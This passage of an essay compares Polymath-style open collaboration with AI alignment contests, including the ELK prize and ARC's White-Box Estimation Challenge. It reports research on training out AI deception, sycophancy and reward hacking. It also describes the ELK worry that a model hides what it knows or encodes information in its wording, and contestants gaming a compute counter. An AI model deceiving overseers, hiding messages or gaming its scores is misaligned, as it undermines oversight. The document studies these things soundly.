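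The Polymath retrospective on the eighth project shows more clearly what small contributions look like. Readers of Tao's posts quickly pointed out typos and minor errors. After participants solved a calculus problem that cut k, the count of numbers in a pattern, to 34,429, somebody soon noticed that an existing paper contained the solution. Thomas Engelsma had computed narrow patterns more than ten years earlier, and he opened his database to the project. When k had fallen to about 6,000, an error term that everyone had safely ignored became large enough to matter. János Pintz, who had been following from outside, sent in a more efficient calculation that nearly removed the error and cut k to about 5,000.

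These people already had the knowledge or the data, so they could help with little new effort, as Gowers and Michael Nielsen had expected a crowd to do. Some occasional participants became regular ones. Pace Nielsen, an assistant professor at Brigham Young University, began by correcting small mistakes in the first paper and asking questions about Tao's posts. In the second phase, he realised that a construction the group was attempting would contradict a known limit on sieve methods. He said so on the blog, and the experts worked out the mathematics behind his observation.

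On an easier problem, newcomers can do more than supply facts. The third mini-Polymath, which took 74 minutes, used a problem about a line that turns about one of several scattered points until it hits another, then turns about that one, and so on forever. Participants had to show that, from a suitable start, the line turns about every point infinitely often. In *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, Ursula Martin and Alison Pease sorted the 174 comments by purpose. A third of them gave examples or counterexamples, and a fifth offered conjectures. Only 24 per cent helped develop the final proof.

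The examples were useful even when mistaken. The problem calls the turning line a windmill, so several people imagined a line that extends from only one side of the pivot. With such a line, a triangle with a point in the middle seems to refute the claim they were trying to prove. Once someone posted an example like this, the others could see that people were reading the problem differently. Anyone can post a counterexample in a minute without knowing how the proof will go.

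But mini-Polymath participants knew that the problem could be solved without advanced mathematics. Kloumann and colleagues compared the two kinds of project and found that a smaller group of people dominated the research projects, so open research is evidently harder to join.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the website Art of Problem Solving have run CrowdMath since 2016. Its organisers choose unsolved problems that school pupils and undergraduates may be able to understand, let anyone enrol, and provide mentors. *CROWDMATH* (Muckatira, Geneson and colleagues, 2026) examines ten years of the project's forum, traces how participants reached 164 new results, and links 88 of them to twelve papers.

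For 81 of the results, the chain of contributing posts has only one post. The average is 2.7 posts and the longest chain has 25. So when a problem is well chosen, one person can often finish a small result in a single contribution. Sixteen chains include a claimed proof with a serious error, and sixteen include a post that finds an error in a claimed proof. The figures probably make collaboration look tidier than it was, because the researchers started from finished results and left out dead ends. The figures also don't show how much each person wrote, and some of the single posts may have come from mentors or regulars.

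### A reader's question and the Erdős discrepancy problem

The best-known small contribution to a Polymath problem came after the project had ended. Polymath5 took on a question that Paul Erdős had posed in the 1930s. He conjectured that in any infinite list of +1s and −1s, you can get a total as far from zero as you like by choosing a step size d, adding up every d-th number, and choosing where to stop. In symbols, for every list x and every limit C there are numbers d and n such that |x_d + x_2d + … + x_nd| > C. For example, if the list is +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, the total for step 1 never gets beyond 1, but step 2 picks out only the −1s, so the total keeps falling without limit.

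The participants used a computer to find a list of 1,124 numbers whose totals never exceed 2, which showed that checking small cases would not settle the conjecture. They also found that they only needed to prove a version of it for multiplicative lists, in which the number in position m × n is the product of the numbers in positions m and n. This simplified the problem because multiplicative lists are a standard subject in number theory. But nobody could prove the simpler version, and the discussion ended in 2012.

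In September 2015, Tao was blogging about sign patterns in multiplicative functions, where Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł had recently made a breakthrough. A reader, Uwe Stroinski, asked in a comment whether this was related to the discrepancy problem. Tao at first thought the resemblance was superficial, but then saw that a result of the kind he had been discussing, together with Polymath5's simplification, would prove Erdős's conjecture. He posted a complete proof later that month and thanked Stroinski in the paper, *The Erdős discrepancy problem*, for suggesting the connection.

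Stroinski only had to know about both subjects and ask a question where Tao would read it, without supplying any part of the proof. The suggestion was so valuable because Tao had worked on Polymath5 and knew the new methods, and because the project's unfinished work was still online for anyone to use. A study of comment threads can miss a contribution this important. Gargiulo and colleagues analysed Polymath5 posts only up to September 2012, three years before the comment that contributed most to the solution.

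### What keeps newcomers silent

Many people who could have helped must have read a thread and posted nothing. Andrew Gibson, the undergraduate who compared Polymath8 to a spectator sport, wrote in the retrospective that he stayed quiet because he had nothing to contribute, and he suspected that many other students had done the same. He may have been right about himself, but some people underestimate what they can do. Jason Dyer, a high-school teacher in Arizona, had assumed that no unsolved problem was approachable, according to a remark quoted in Inverse's *Dream Teams*. Taking part in Polymath1 gave him more confidence.

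One obstacle is the pace of discussion, which reached about fifty comments a day at the height of Polymath8. Gergely Harcos, a number theorist who likes to check every line, found it hard enough just to read everything. He became a kind of early referee for the project, but people with less time or less background would have given up. Even in the mini-Polymath, other participants were likely to ignore a long answer to an old thread because the discussion had moved on, so newcomers who spent an hour checking their work before posting were at a disadvantage.

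Participants were also afraid of being wrong in public. A bad idea posted on a Polymath blog stays there for any mathematician to read, whereas in an ordinary collaboration only the co-authors hear it. Philippe Michel described this as a "vertiginous feeling" and also worried that he was contributing less than others. Andrew Sutherland more than once wished he could take back something obviously wrong. Harcos posted several different proofs of an inequality that turned out to be false. Pace Nielsen had not realised how many people were reading until colleagues told him they were impressed by his bravery.

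Harcos, Michel and Sutherland all came to accept this, and Sutherland came to think that getting used to making mistakes was good for him. But they were established researchers and the ones who stayed. James Maynard, who was early in his career, thought he had been lucky not to know how many people would see his comments. He posted half-finished ideas that he might otherwise have kept back, and he believed some of them were more useful than a polished version would have been a few days later.

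A host can write summaries for people who arrive late or, as CrowdMath's mentors sometimes do, post hints to get a discussion going. Letting newcomers use pseudonyms would make mistakes less embarrassing, but it would also make it harder to know whom to trust. I doubt any of these measures would help as much as choosing a problem with parts that a newcomer can understand in an evening.

### Human ideas and automated researchers

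AI agents can now do much of what occasional participants used to contribute, so human volunteers need to offer something else. Agents can find a lemma in an existing paper, search for a counterexample, write a quick program, and post ideas that may be wrong without risking embarrassment.

Alignment research provides some direct evidence. Earlier in 2026, two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving on published methods for weak-to-strong generalization, in which a small model supervises a large one. They closed 23 per cent of the gap between the two models. Claude agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and closed 97 per cent at a cost of about $18,000. According to The Decoder, however, the improvement vanished in production, so the high score on one task was a poor guide to what would work elsewhere.

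Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), working through an Anthropic fellowship programme, tried a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten ways in which models misbehave, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how someone measures success). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the fault out of a small model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours.

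The score came from three to five benchmarks, which are fixed tests of a model's behaviour. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed. They combined these results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents to test whether improvements carried over.

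The best methods closed from 26 per cent of the gap for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking. On all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. However, the models' instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the ability check's samples were too small to rule out these drops.

For comparison, 28 people each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper about at least one of the failures. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and the researchers turned each idea into a working method and scored it the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the people received $150.

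Chen and colleagues rightly don't regard this as a direct comparison. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure, and luck tends to inflate the best of many noisy scores. The people had one attempt and never saw a result. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. A researcher who saw that a method was damaging the model would normally adjust it and try again.

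The agents were also organised much more like a Polymath project than the people were. They posted every result to a shared forum with the code, could build on one another's methods, and shared a leaderboard. When the researchers removed the forum in a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent, though a single run is only weak evidence that the forum helped. The human experts worked separately and submitted finished proposals, as in a contest. Nobody tested what 28 people would have achieved with a shared forum and a steady supply of results.

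The researchers tested whether human ideas gave the agents a better start. They launched 30 runs that each began from a human proposal and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. The agents tended to converge on one type of method, and on sycophancy 98 per cent of their proposals used the same basic approach, but giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that outsiders can contribute by suggesting things to try. However, all the agents had already read surveys of the published literature, so the experiment measured what one more idea adds to a large body of existing human research, not the value of that research.

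The result also covers only failures that already have a benchmark, since without one the agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues note that some faults have no test because they are new, rare or too minor in today's models, and warn that their findings may not extend to research whose results are hard to judge. In a separate test, they found that training against a single benchmark did not produce improvements that generalised, so each failure needs several good benchmarks. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 of a model's answers.

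People who can spare only a few hours may be most useful here. A nurse or a tax adviser who uses an AI system at work may notice a kind of misleading answer that no benchmark covers. Someone reading 25 test examples may see that the scoring rewards the wrong thing. Like the counterexamples in the mini-Polymath, such contributions are short, don't require an understanding of the whole project and can change what everyone else is working on. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find. No one has yet shown that volunteers would do the human part of this work well.

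AI also lets people contribute results they could not have produced alone. Hayadan's *Artificial intelligence helps solve mathematical problems that have remained open for decades* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve a problem that had been open for sixty years, without understanding it. Someone else then has to make sense of such a result, and a host who welcomes such help will also receive many worthless AI-written submissions.

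### Inviting AI agents into Polymath

Some of the people behind Polymath want to bring AI agents into the discussion. In April 2026, Kalai announced on the polymath blog (*Polymath News and AI*) that he planned to run some projects that do this with Nissan Hajaj of Google Research and the physicist Ido Kaminer. He also mentioned that Gowers had proposed a new Polymath project on an algebra problem, with some use of AI.

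In the plan Hajaj and Kaminer describe, the organisers would post a problem as usual and AI agents would join in through the comments. Each agent would get a standard prompt to write three or four paragraphs, which might contain a new idea, a response to an earlier comment, a counterexample or a computer experiment. This is very close to what people were expected to contribute under the original rules. In a second stage, people would keep using the comments while agents posted through a software interface. Hajaj also imagines later versions in which AI helps to run the site by writing and reviewing material and moderating the discussion, but the blog experiments would stop at the second stage.

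Polymath Plus would give AI more responsibility by having it manage the discussion from the start. Renaissance Philanthropy says people would use the platform to simplify known theorems as well as to work on unsolved problems. The platform's team has experience with volunteers. Pietro Michelucci founded Stall Catchers, in which members of the public help with scientific research, and Greg Lipstein co-founded a company that runs data science competitions. The team also includes Dyer, the teacher from Polymath1.

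An AI administrator could remove some of the obstacles that kept newcomers out. It could tell late arrivals what has happened so far, or privately check an idea that someone is nervous about posting. But if everyone checked their ideas privately first, the group would see fewer of the half-formed ideas that Maynard thought were useful.

A model used to highlight comments would also have to recognise which ones matter, and the CrowdMath data give reason for caution. Muckatira and colleagues tested whether six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, could predict which of four posts came next in a discussion. The models were right 83 to 88 per cent of the time. But when they had to classify posts as making partial progress, completing a result, containing an error or finding one, the best model scored only 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models often labelled finished results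 as partial progress, sometimes because the writing was informal. They labelled other posts as containing errors, and more than half of those posts belonged to work that later appeared in a peer-reviewed paper. Newer models may well do better, but until someone has checked, a host who lets a model choose which comments to highlight risks losing good contributions from occasional participants, who are the least likely to repeat them.

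## Open alignment contests compared with open collaboration

Alignment organisations have usually sought outside help through open contests, in which people work separately, as the 28 human experts did in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. In one such contest, the 2026 White-Box Estimation Challenge, some contestants began to work much as Polymath participants do, even though the prizes gave them good reasons not to.

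### How the two formats differ

| | Polymath project | Open contest |
|---|---|---|
| What people share, and when | Half-formed ideas, as soon as someone else could take them over | Finished entries, at the deadline or later |
| Who combines the pieces | The participants, with a host who keeps track of the whole argument | Usually nobody, so each contestant needs a complete answer |
| Who earns money | Nobody; the participants publish a joint paper | The winners |
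| Partial ideas | Others can finish them | They earn something only if the rules allow for it |
| Failed ideas | They stay on the blog or wiki as a warning | They usually stay in the contestant's notes |

Fear that others will steal an idea makes people post sooner in a Polymath project, as Gowers expected, but it makes them keep quiet in a contest, because posting early gives the idea to rivals.

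Contests can grow more easily than open collaborations, though. Extra contestants add work only for the judges, and hardly any if a computer can score the entries, whereas new Polymath participants give the others more to read. Contestants can also work at their own pace, which would suit people who found the Polymath threads too fast.

Contests lead to duplicated work because contestants can't see when someone else has already tried an approach and failed. And if two people each have half of a solution, both may lose.

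### The AI Alignment Prize

In November 2017, Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano announced a prize for new ideas about AI alignment. Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, funded it. Entrants chose their own questions and could write at any length, as long as they first published their work online during the round.

| Round closed | Entries | Winning entries | Total paid |
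|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| Spring 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

The four rounds add up to $60,000. (The prize's page on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, gives a total of $50,000, which does not match its own figures for the rounds.) The organisers had planned to pay $5,000 in the first round, but tripled the sum because they received more and better entries than they had hoped for.

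The organizers ended the prize when they announced the last winners in January 2019. They wrote that it had stimulated good work, but that participation had slowed from round to round and the prize was not worth continuing in its current form. The average payout per entry rose from less than $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the last, so too little money can't explain the decline. The first rounds may have drawn on ideas that people already had and only needed a reason to write up.

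Critics complained that the prize paid for work that people would have done anyway, and the list of winners partly supports this. One of the two first prizes in the last round went to Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for a series of posts on agents that are part of the world they reason about, which they worked on as part of their jobs at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The other went to Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student, for a way to penalise AI systems that have large side effects. Turner later led the work on power-seeking theorems described earlier. The prize may have encouraged him, but he was already working on the subject. The prize set no question, so it is hard to tell which entries it prompted.

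This contest resembled open collaboration in that the entries were public and readers could comment on them. But the prize money went to people for their own posts and papers, so someone who spent an evening finding a flaw in another person's entry received none of it.

### The prize for eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, in 2021. That December he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published a report on a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the cameras will show if it takes various actions, and people choose the action whose predicted video looks best. But a thief could steal the diamond and stick a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look fine, even though the system might have worked out that the diamond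 was gone. The problem is how to train the system to tell people what it has worked out.

You could add a component, the reporter, and train it to answer questions on examples where people know the truth. Two different reporters would answer all of these correctly. One reports the information the system holds, and the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading, which is when the answer matters. ARC wanted a training method that reliably produces the first, honest kind.

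Contestants described a method in words, and the judges looked for a counterexample, meaning a plausible story in which the method produces the wrong reporter. ARC's report already contained counterexamples to the more obvious methods. A proposal that none of these ruled out could win money even if the judges then thought of a new counterexample. The format suited a conceptual problem well because it needed no experiments and because most readers can follow and accept a good counterexample, whereas conceptual work usually lacks results they can agree on. The judges still had to decide which stories were plausible.

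ARC received 197 proposals in January and February 2022 and gave awards to more than a quarter of them. The awards were 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody had solved the problem, so all of the money went to partial ideas.

Christiano and Xu wrote that several proposals contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to them. Most explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and the proposals were more similar than the two had expected. They could sort about 90 per cent of the proposals into families, each with its own counterexample. One family trained the reporter to be useful to a second AI system. The idea was that a reporter that only imitates a person would give the second system no useful information. The counterexample is a reporter that gives the answers people expect but encodes useful information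 in its choice of words, which the second system can decode.

In a Polymath thread, the first person to suggest this would have received the counterexample within a day or so, and everyone else could have started from there. The contest instead paid many people for reaching the same point separately. They probably learned more by working it out than by reading a thread, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) may have valued that. A footnote in its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) describes ARC's earlier prizes as either more pedagogical or less central to its research agenda. ELK was central to that agenda, so it was presumably one of the more pedagogical prizes.

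### Collecting examples and collecting ideas

In 2022, Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest whose work was easier to divide. Language models generally improve with size, and the organisers offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger models do worse. Contestants wrote sets of test questions, and the organisers ran models of different sizes on them. In one winning task, the question redefines π as 462 and then asks for its first digit. Larger models were more likely to answer 3, from memory, instead of 4.

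Eleven tasks won $5,000 each, and the organisers awarded none of the larger prizes. They gave contestants feedback after the first of two rounds, so people could improve a partial idea and resubmit it. They also combined the winning tasks in a joint paper. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google soon tested the eleven tasks on a larger model and found that performance still fell with size on only four. Other researchers could check and extend the results this quickly because each entry was a dataset that anyone could run.

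In the same year Apart Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, opened a website called AI Safety Ideas, where people could post research ideas, comment on other people's and report results. The site is the closest that alignment researchers have come to a general platform for open collaboration, but it did not grow into a lasting research community. Apart's main activity became research sprints, hackathons in which teams work on a set theme, usually over a weekend, and submit a report to judges. Apart helps some teams develop their reports into papers.

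Unlike a Polymath project, a site full of ideas has no shared problem and no host. Nobody is waiting for a particular contribution, so people have little reason to make one in any given week. A sprint provides a theme and a deadline, but participants go back to submitting separate entries.

### Estimating the output of a random network

ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge of 2026 set a problem whose answers a computer can mark. In the long run, ARC wants to answer questions such as whether an AI system would undermine human control in an unusual situation. Even testing a system on a huge number of inputs may not answer this, because a very capable system may recognise the tests. ARC would like to work out the answer from the system's weights, the numbers that developers adjust in training. Researchers find this hard even for tiny trained networks, so the contest used networks with random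 weights.

In Phase 1, which ran from 18 June to 31 July, each network had 32 layers of 256 neurons. The input was 256 random numbers drawn from a bell curve. Each neuron added up the previous layer's values, multiplied by its weights, and replaced a negative total with zero. Contestants had to write a program that took a network's weights and estimated the average value of each neuron in the last layer over all possible inputs.

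The obvious method is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. Each program could use 272 billion arithmetic operations per network, enough for about 65,000 runs. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the reference answers came from roughly 15,000 times as much sampling, so contestants had no hope of matching them by brute force. (AIcrowd is the company that ran the contest with ARC.)

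Contestants wanted the lowest possible score:

score = error × max(0.1, compute used / budget)

A program's error is the average squared difference between its estimates and the reference answers for the last layer. Its score is that error multiplied by the fraction of the budget it uses, with a minimum multiplier of 0.1. AIcrowd's overview page gives the minimum as 0.5, but its *scoring model* documentation gives 0.1, and the scores match that. For example, one entry with an error of 1.218 × 10⁻⁶ used 10.95 per cent of the budget and scored 1.334 × 10⁻⁷, which is the error times 0.1095. If a program exceeds the budget on a network, all its estimates for that network count as zeros and the resulting error gets no discount.

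Under this formula, a contestant who relies on plain sampling gets the same score with many runs as with few, down to the minimum multiplier. Suppose the budget is B, each run of the network takes c operations, and the results vary from run to run with variance V. Then n runs give an error of about V/n and use a share cn/B of the budget. The score is about (V/n) × (cn/B) = Vc/B, which doesn't depend on n. To do better, contestants have to make each run use fewer operations or give more information, or find a method that doesn't sample.

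### One entry in detail

*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, by the contestant skye_nygaard (2026), describes an entry that did both of the first two. (Most contestants are known only by their usernames.) Instead of random inputs, the program used 66,048 fixed ones whose directions are spread very evenly. They form 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions, together with the opposite of each direction (129 × 256 × 2 = 66,048). An average over these inputs comes closer to the true average than one over the same number of random inputs.

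On the 50 public test networks, the program had an average error of 2.416 × 10⁻⁷ and used 64.154 per cent of the budget, so its score was 2.416 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.64154 = 1.55 × 10⁻⁷. Plain sampling scores about 6.47 × 10⁻⁷, which is 4.2 times worse.

An earlier version used almost the whole budget, so skye_nygaard replaced ordinary matrix multiplication with a known shortcut. If you divide two matrices into quarters, you can multiply them with seven smaller multiplications instead of the usual eight. Five levels of division leave 7⁵ = 16,807 small products instead of 8⁵ = 32,768. On a set of development networks, the share of the budget used fell from 98.86 to 64.27 per cent and the score fell from 2.26 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.46 × 10⁻⁷, while the error barely changed.

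The shortcut improved the score by a factor of 1.54, about as much as the evenly spread inputs had, but it adds nothing to what is known about neural networks. The program also returned zeros for layers 1 to 30, because only the last layer counted towards the score. ARC hoped for methods that analyse the weights, but this program used an exact formula for the first layer and then ran every network on the same set of inputs.

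Other good entries were similar. ARC had strongly expected the best methods to avoid sampling altogether, but AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the top methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on it. Contestants had improved exactly what the organisers measured, and the organisers had to change the problem to bring the measure closer to what they wanted. For Phase 2 they switched to networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, which they expected to suit analytical methods better.

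### Protecting the score

The two phases together offered $150,000, so contestants had a reason to lower their scores without improving their estimates. One way was to tune a program to the 50 public networks. The contestant marius_binner started the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question* (2026) after noticing an entry that used exactly the same amount of compute on every private test network but varying amounts on the public ones, a pattern very unlikely to arise by chance.

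Sharada Mohanty of AIcrowd replied that the public leaderboard would not decide the prizes. After each phase, teams choose up to two entries, and AIcrowd runs them on networks that nobody has seen. The rankings depend only on this private re-run, which also protects against luck in the choice of public networks. The contestant keenanpepper calculated that a random draw would produce 50 networks as easy as the public ones only about once in 500 times.

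Another way was to fool the program that counts operations. ARC warned at the start that contestants could easily do this, for instance by changing the count in the computer's memory. It told them they were responsible for making sure their entries did not fool the program, even if an AI system had written the code.

The Phase 1 rules also let programs bypass the counter by doing some of their work with other software. AIcrowd counted this work by the second instead, at a rate meant to be unfavourable. Some contestants thought the rate still left room for abuse. A forum post, *Recommendation*, proposed counting only operations that went through the official counter and forbidding everything else. The Phase 2 rules are very similar. Contestants may no longer bundle other numerical software, use compiled code, run several processes at once or interfere with the counter. Work outside the counter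 may take at most 0.4 seconds per network, and only for bookkeeping. Automated checks run on every entry, sometimes followed by an AI-assisted check, and a person reviews whatever is still unclear.

Contestants did much of the policing themselves. For much of Phase 1, the top two scores on the public leaderboard, about 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, were far better than any published method could explain. Several contestants worked out how accurate legitimate methods could be and concluded that these scores were too good for those methods. Both scores disappeared without a technical explanation when AIcrowd recalculated the leaderboard in August. Another contestant, mliston, found that the counter did not count the additions in one unusual type of operation, which roughly doubled the budget. After using the bug to reach eleventh place, mliston reported it and declared that score invalid. In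 September or October, before teams chose their final Phase 2 entries, Mohanty said that AIcrowd planned to fix the problems contestants had reported and rescore the affected entries.

### Paying for explanations

ARC set aside some of the prize money for ideas rather than scores. In Phase 1, the prizes are $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 for the three best scores and $10,000 for the best algorithmic contribution. Phase 2 doubles all four amounts. Contestants can also win community prizes, typically $500 to $5,000, for things like bug reports, feedback and public write-ups.

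The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awards its algorithmic prize to the method it judges to most improve understanding of the problem, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026). ARC is less interested in methods that rely on heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or indecipherable code. To be considered, contestants must submit a write-up of one scored entry, and ARC encourages them to include failed attempts. They may submit it privately or post it on the forum, but only public write-ups also count for a community prize. Prize winners must release their code under an open-source licence, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*.

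ARC encouraged contestants to use AI as much as they liked, partly to find out how far AI could get on a well-defined problem. In return, it asked them to be fully open about which code and text AI had produced. A contestant who isn't sure why a program works should label the explanation as a guess, and judges who notice a dubious claim stated as fact may skip the entry.

The rule led to some unusually frank statements. AI agents wrote most of skye_nygaard's code and helped draft the write-up. The contestant lists the few things they checked personally, such as the official scores, and says their account of how the method works is based on reading code they "did not write line by line". Another contestant, andrei_bulzan, submitted an 82-page report and said they had not touched a line of code in their editor during the competition. Statements like these are more useful to a judge than a confident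 explanation that the contestant never checked. But they depend on contestants being honest, since ARC has no reliable way to tell how much AI someone used.

### How contestants began to share their work

Contestants published dozens of posts on the contest's forum during and after Phase 1. On 13 August, *A technique census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) sorted the methods in all 53 forum topics into seven families, with the measured result of each. It also recorded the points on which teams agreed and listed open problems. An update five days later, under the same title (jamesrahenry, 2026), added fourteen more topics.

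Gowers and Tao did the same work for Polymath1 when they summarised the threads, but jamesrahenry is a security engineer who came 133rd out of 311 entrants and used AI to help digest the material. Summarising a contest afterwards evidently doesn't require one of its strongest entrants. Hosting a project is harder, because someone also has to judge which idea deserves attention next.

Several other Polymath habits appeared on the forum:

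- **Shared resources.** During the competition, keenanpepper published large datasets of random networks with accurately measured averages, and several other teams relied on them.
- **Dead ends.** The contestant violeta posted a list of 69 approaches that had failed, with the measurement that ruled each one out.
- **Corrections.** Contestants traced several discouraging results to a wrong sign in a standard formula. The census itself needed a correction, which its author made after another contestant pointed out the mistake.
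- **Quick answers.** In a write-up, keenanpepper asked whether analytical formulas lose to sampling because the networks are too deep or too narrow. Within about a day, jamesrahenry had tested 35 combinations of depth and width and replied that both matter, but width matters more.

Some of this led to better entries. The contestant pranay212 combined another team's published method for skipping neurons that are always off with a set of evenly spread inputs, and reached an error of 1.546 × 10⁻⁷. The lowest error in any earlier write-up was 2.18 × 10⁻⁷. Others proved theorems about why the evenly spread inputs work. The contestant kaileh57 proved that, on an idealised version of the problem, no other fixed set of the same size with non-negative weights can do more than about 0.02 per cent better, so anyone who reads the proof can stop looking for a better set.

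But the sharing came late, and most contestants did not take part. In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry counts only twenty contestants who published their findings. One of them found that 864 of 1,405 scored entries did better than that contestant's own, almost all without any public explanation. jamesrahenry attributes this to the prizes, since contestants compete for score prizes by keeping quiet and for contribution prizes by publishing. Most write-ups appeared only after Phase 1 had closed, and some left out components that the contestants might still want to use.

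At least four teams built the same set of 66,048 inputs. The first two did so independently, which is good evidence that the construction works, but a Polymath project would have needed only one team to build it and another to check it. One team found that the last of the 129 sets of directions reduced the error by about 19 per cent, while another contestant put the reduction at about 1 per cent. They would have had to explain the difference in a joint paper, but the contest did not require anyone to reconcile the write-ups.

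The contest's most valuable idea may still be unpublished. After AIcrowd removed the two suspicious scores, ednacob took first place with a score of 1.845 × 10⁻⁸. The error was about five times lower than evenly spread inputs allow, and as of mid-August ednacob had not explained how it was achieved. In a Polymath project, other participants could have started building on the idea as soon as ednacob posted it.

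Phase 2 submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and the winners were due to be announced on 15 November, according to a contestant's forum post. No final results for either phase were known by early December. The public scores are therefore provisional, and it is too early to say whether contestants found the kind of method ARC wanted.

### When a prize is worth offering

A prize sponsor does not have to know in advance who can solve the problem. Grant-makers and employers have to choose people first, and they tend to choose those with the usual qualifications. Phase 1 of ARC's contest attracted 311 entrants for $50,000, less than a researcher's annual salary in many places. A scored contest also takes less of an expert's attention to run than a Polymath project. Tao put aside his own research to host Polymath8, whereas ARC could leave much of the daily work to AIcrowd.

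The contestants carry the risk instead. Most of the 311 will earn nothing, however good their work, and some paid for large amounts of AI use as well as giving their time. People with a salary or savings can afford this more easily, which weakens the claim that prizes are open to everyone.

A prize is also wasted if it does not change what people do. The AI Alignment Prize ran this risk because it accepted any new idea, including those that researchers were already working on. Contests with a set task are less likely to have this problem. Probably few people would have estimated the outputs of random networks in their spare time if ARC had not asked them to.

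Organisers can reduce the secrecy that prizes encourage. The Inverse Scaling Prize combined its winners' work in one paper, and Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* promises group authorship of its paper to every team that submits an entry. ARC's community prizes come closest to paying for collaboration itself, but they are worth at most $5,000, compared with $50,000 for the best score in Phase 2. A sponsor could instead award most of the money for ideas that other contestants used, and set regular deadlines for publishing ideas during the contest. Judges would then have to trace who used which ideas, which is harder than ranking entries by score.

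AI is changing which problems suit a prize. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports a counterexample to a conjecture related to the contest. The conjecture was, roughly, that an analytical method can always do strictly better than sampling. ARC's staff and visitors had spent about a person-year on it when an internal OpenAI model found the counterexample, which they verified in Lean, software that checks proofs. They now think spending that effort was a strategic mistake, mainly because they could have predicted that AI would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC has since moved effort towards conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

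The problems that are easiest to score are often ones that AI can work on alone, so prizes for them increasingly pay people to run AI systems. This makes human effort more valuable on conceptual problems like ELK, where separate entries led to much repetition. A sponsor who wants outside help with such a problem could start with a public thread of proposals and counterexamples, and pay for contributions that advance the discussion. The second person to think of an idea could then read why the first version failed.

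## How a stranger's contribution can be checked

AIcrowd did not need to know who had entered the White-Box Estimation Challenge, or whether they were competent, because it could run their programs on networks nobody had seen. Few alignment projects can check contributions this easily. A contribution is checkable to the extent that people can judge it without trusting its author, or even knowing who the author is. A host can accept highly checkable work from anybody, but when work is hard to check, the host has to rely on the author's reputation, which newcomers don't have.

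### Five kinds of check

The table lists five ways to check research, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Check | What it establishes | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions | Whether those definitions and assumptions are the right ones | Writing the proof in a formal language, and reading the statement carefully |
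| Score on hidden tests | The method works on average on cases its author could not see | Rare failures, and cases unlike the tests | Building good tests and keeping them secret; scoring is usually cheap |
| Search for counterexamples | A single valid counterexample refutes a general claim | Finding none means little unless capable people have looked hard | Little for the judge, an unpredictable amount for the searchers |
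| Independent replication | The result does not depend on one team's slips or luck | Flaws in the design that both teams share | Often about as much as the original work |
| Expert judgement | Knowledgeable people find the work sound | Errors that experts tend to share or overlook | Hours or months of scarce people's time |

The order is debatable. A counterexample settles a question more firmly than any test score, though it can only show that a claim is false, and a careful replication is worth more than a badly designed test. The other four methods also need expert judgement, since somebody has to decide that a theorem states the right thing or that the tests are representative.

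### The Equational Theories Project

In November 2014, Terence Tao predicted on a panel that mathematicians would one day work on projects with hundreds of others, and that computers would check the results instead of referees. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026), this met with more disbelief than anything else in the discussion. Ten years later, Tao tried this kind of collaboration. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than fifty people answered 22 million small mathematical questions without having to trust one another's proofs.

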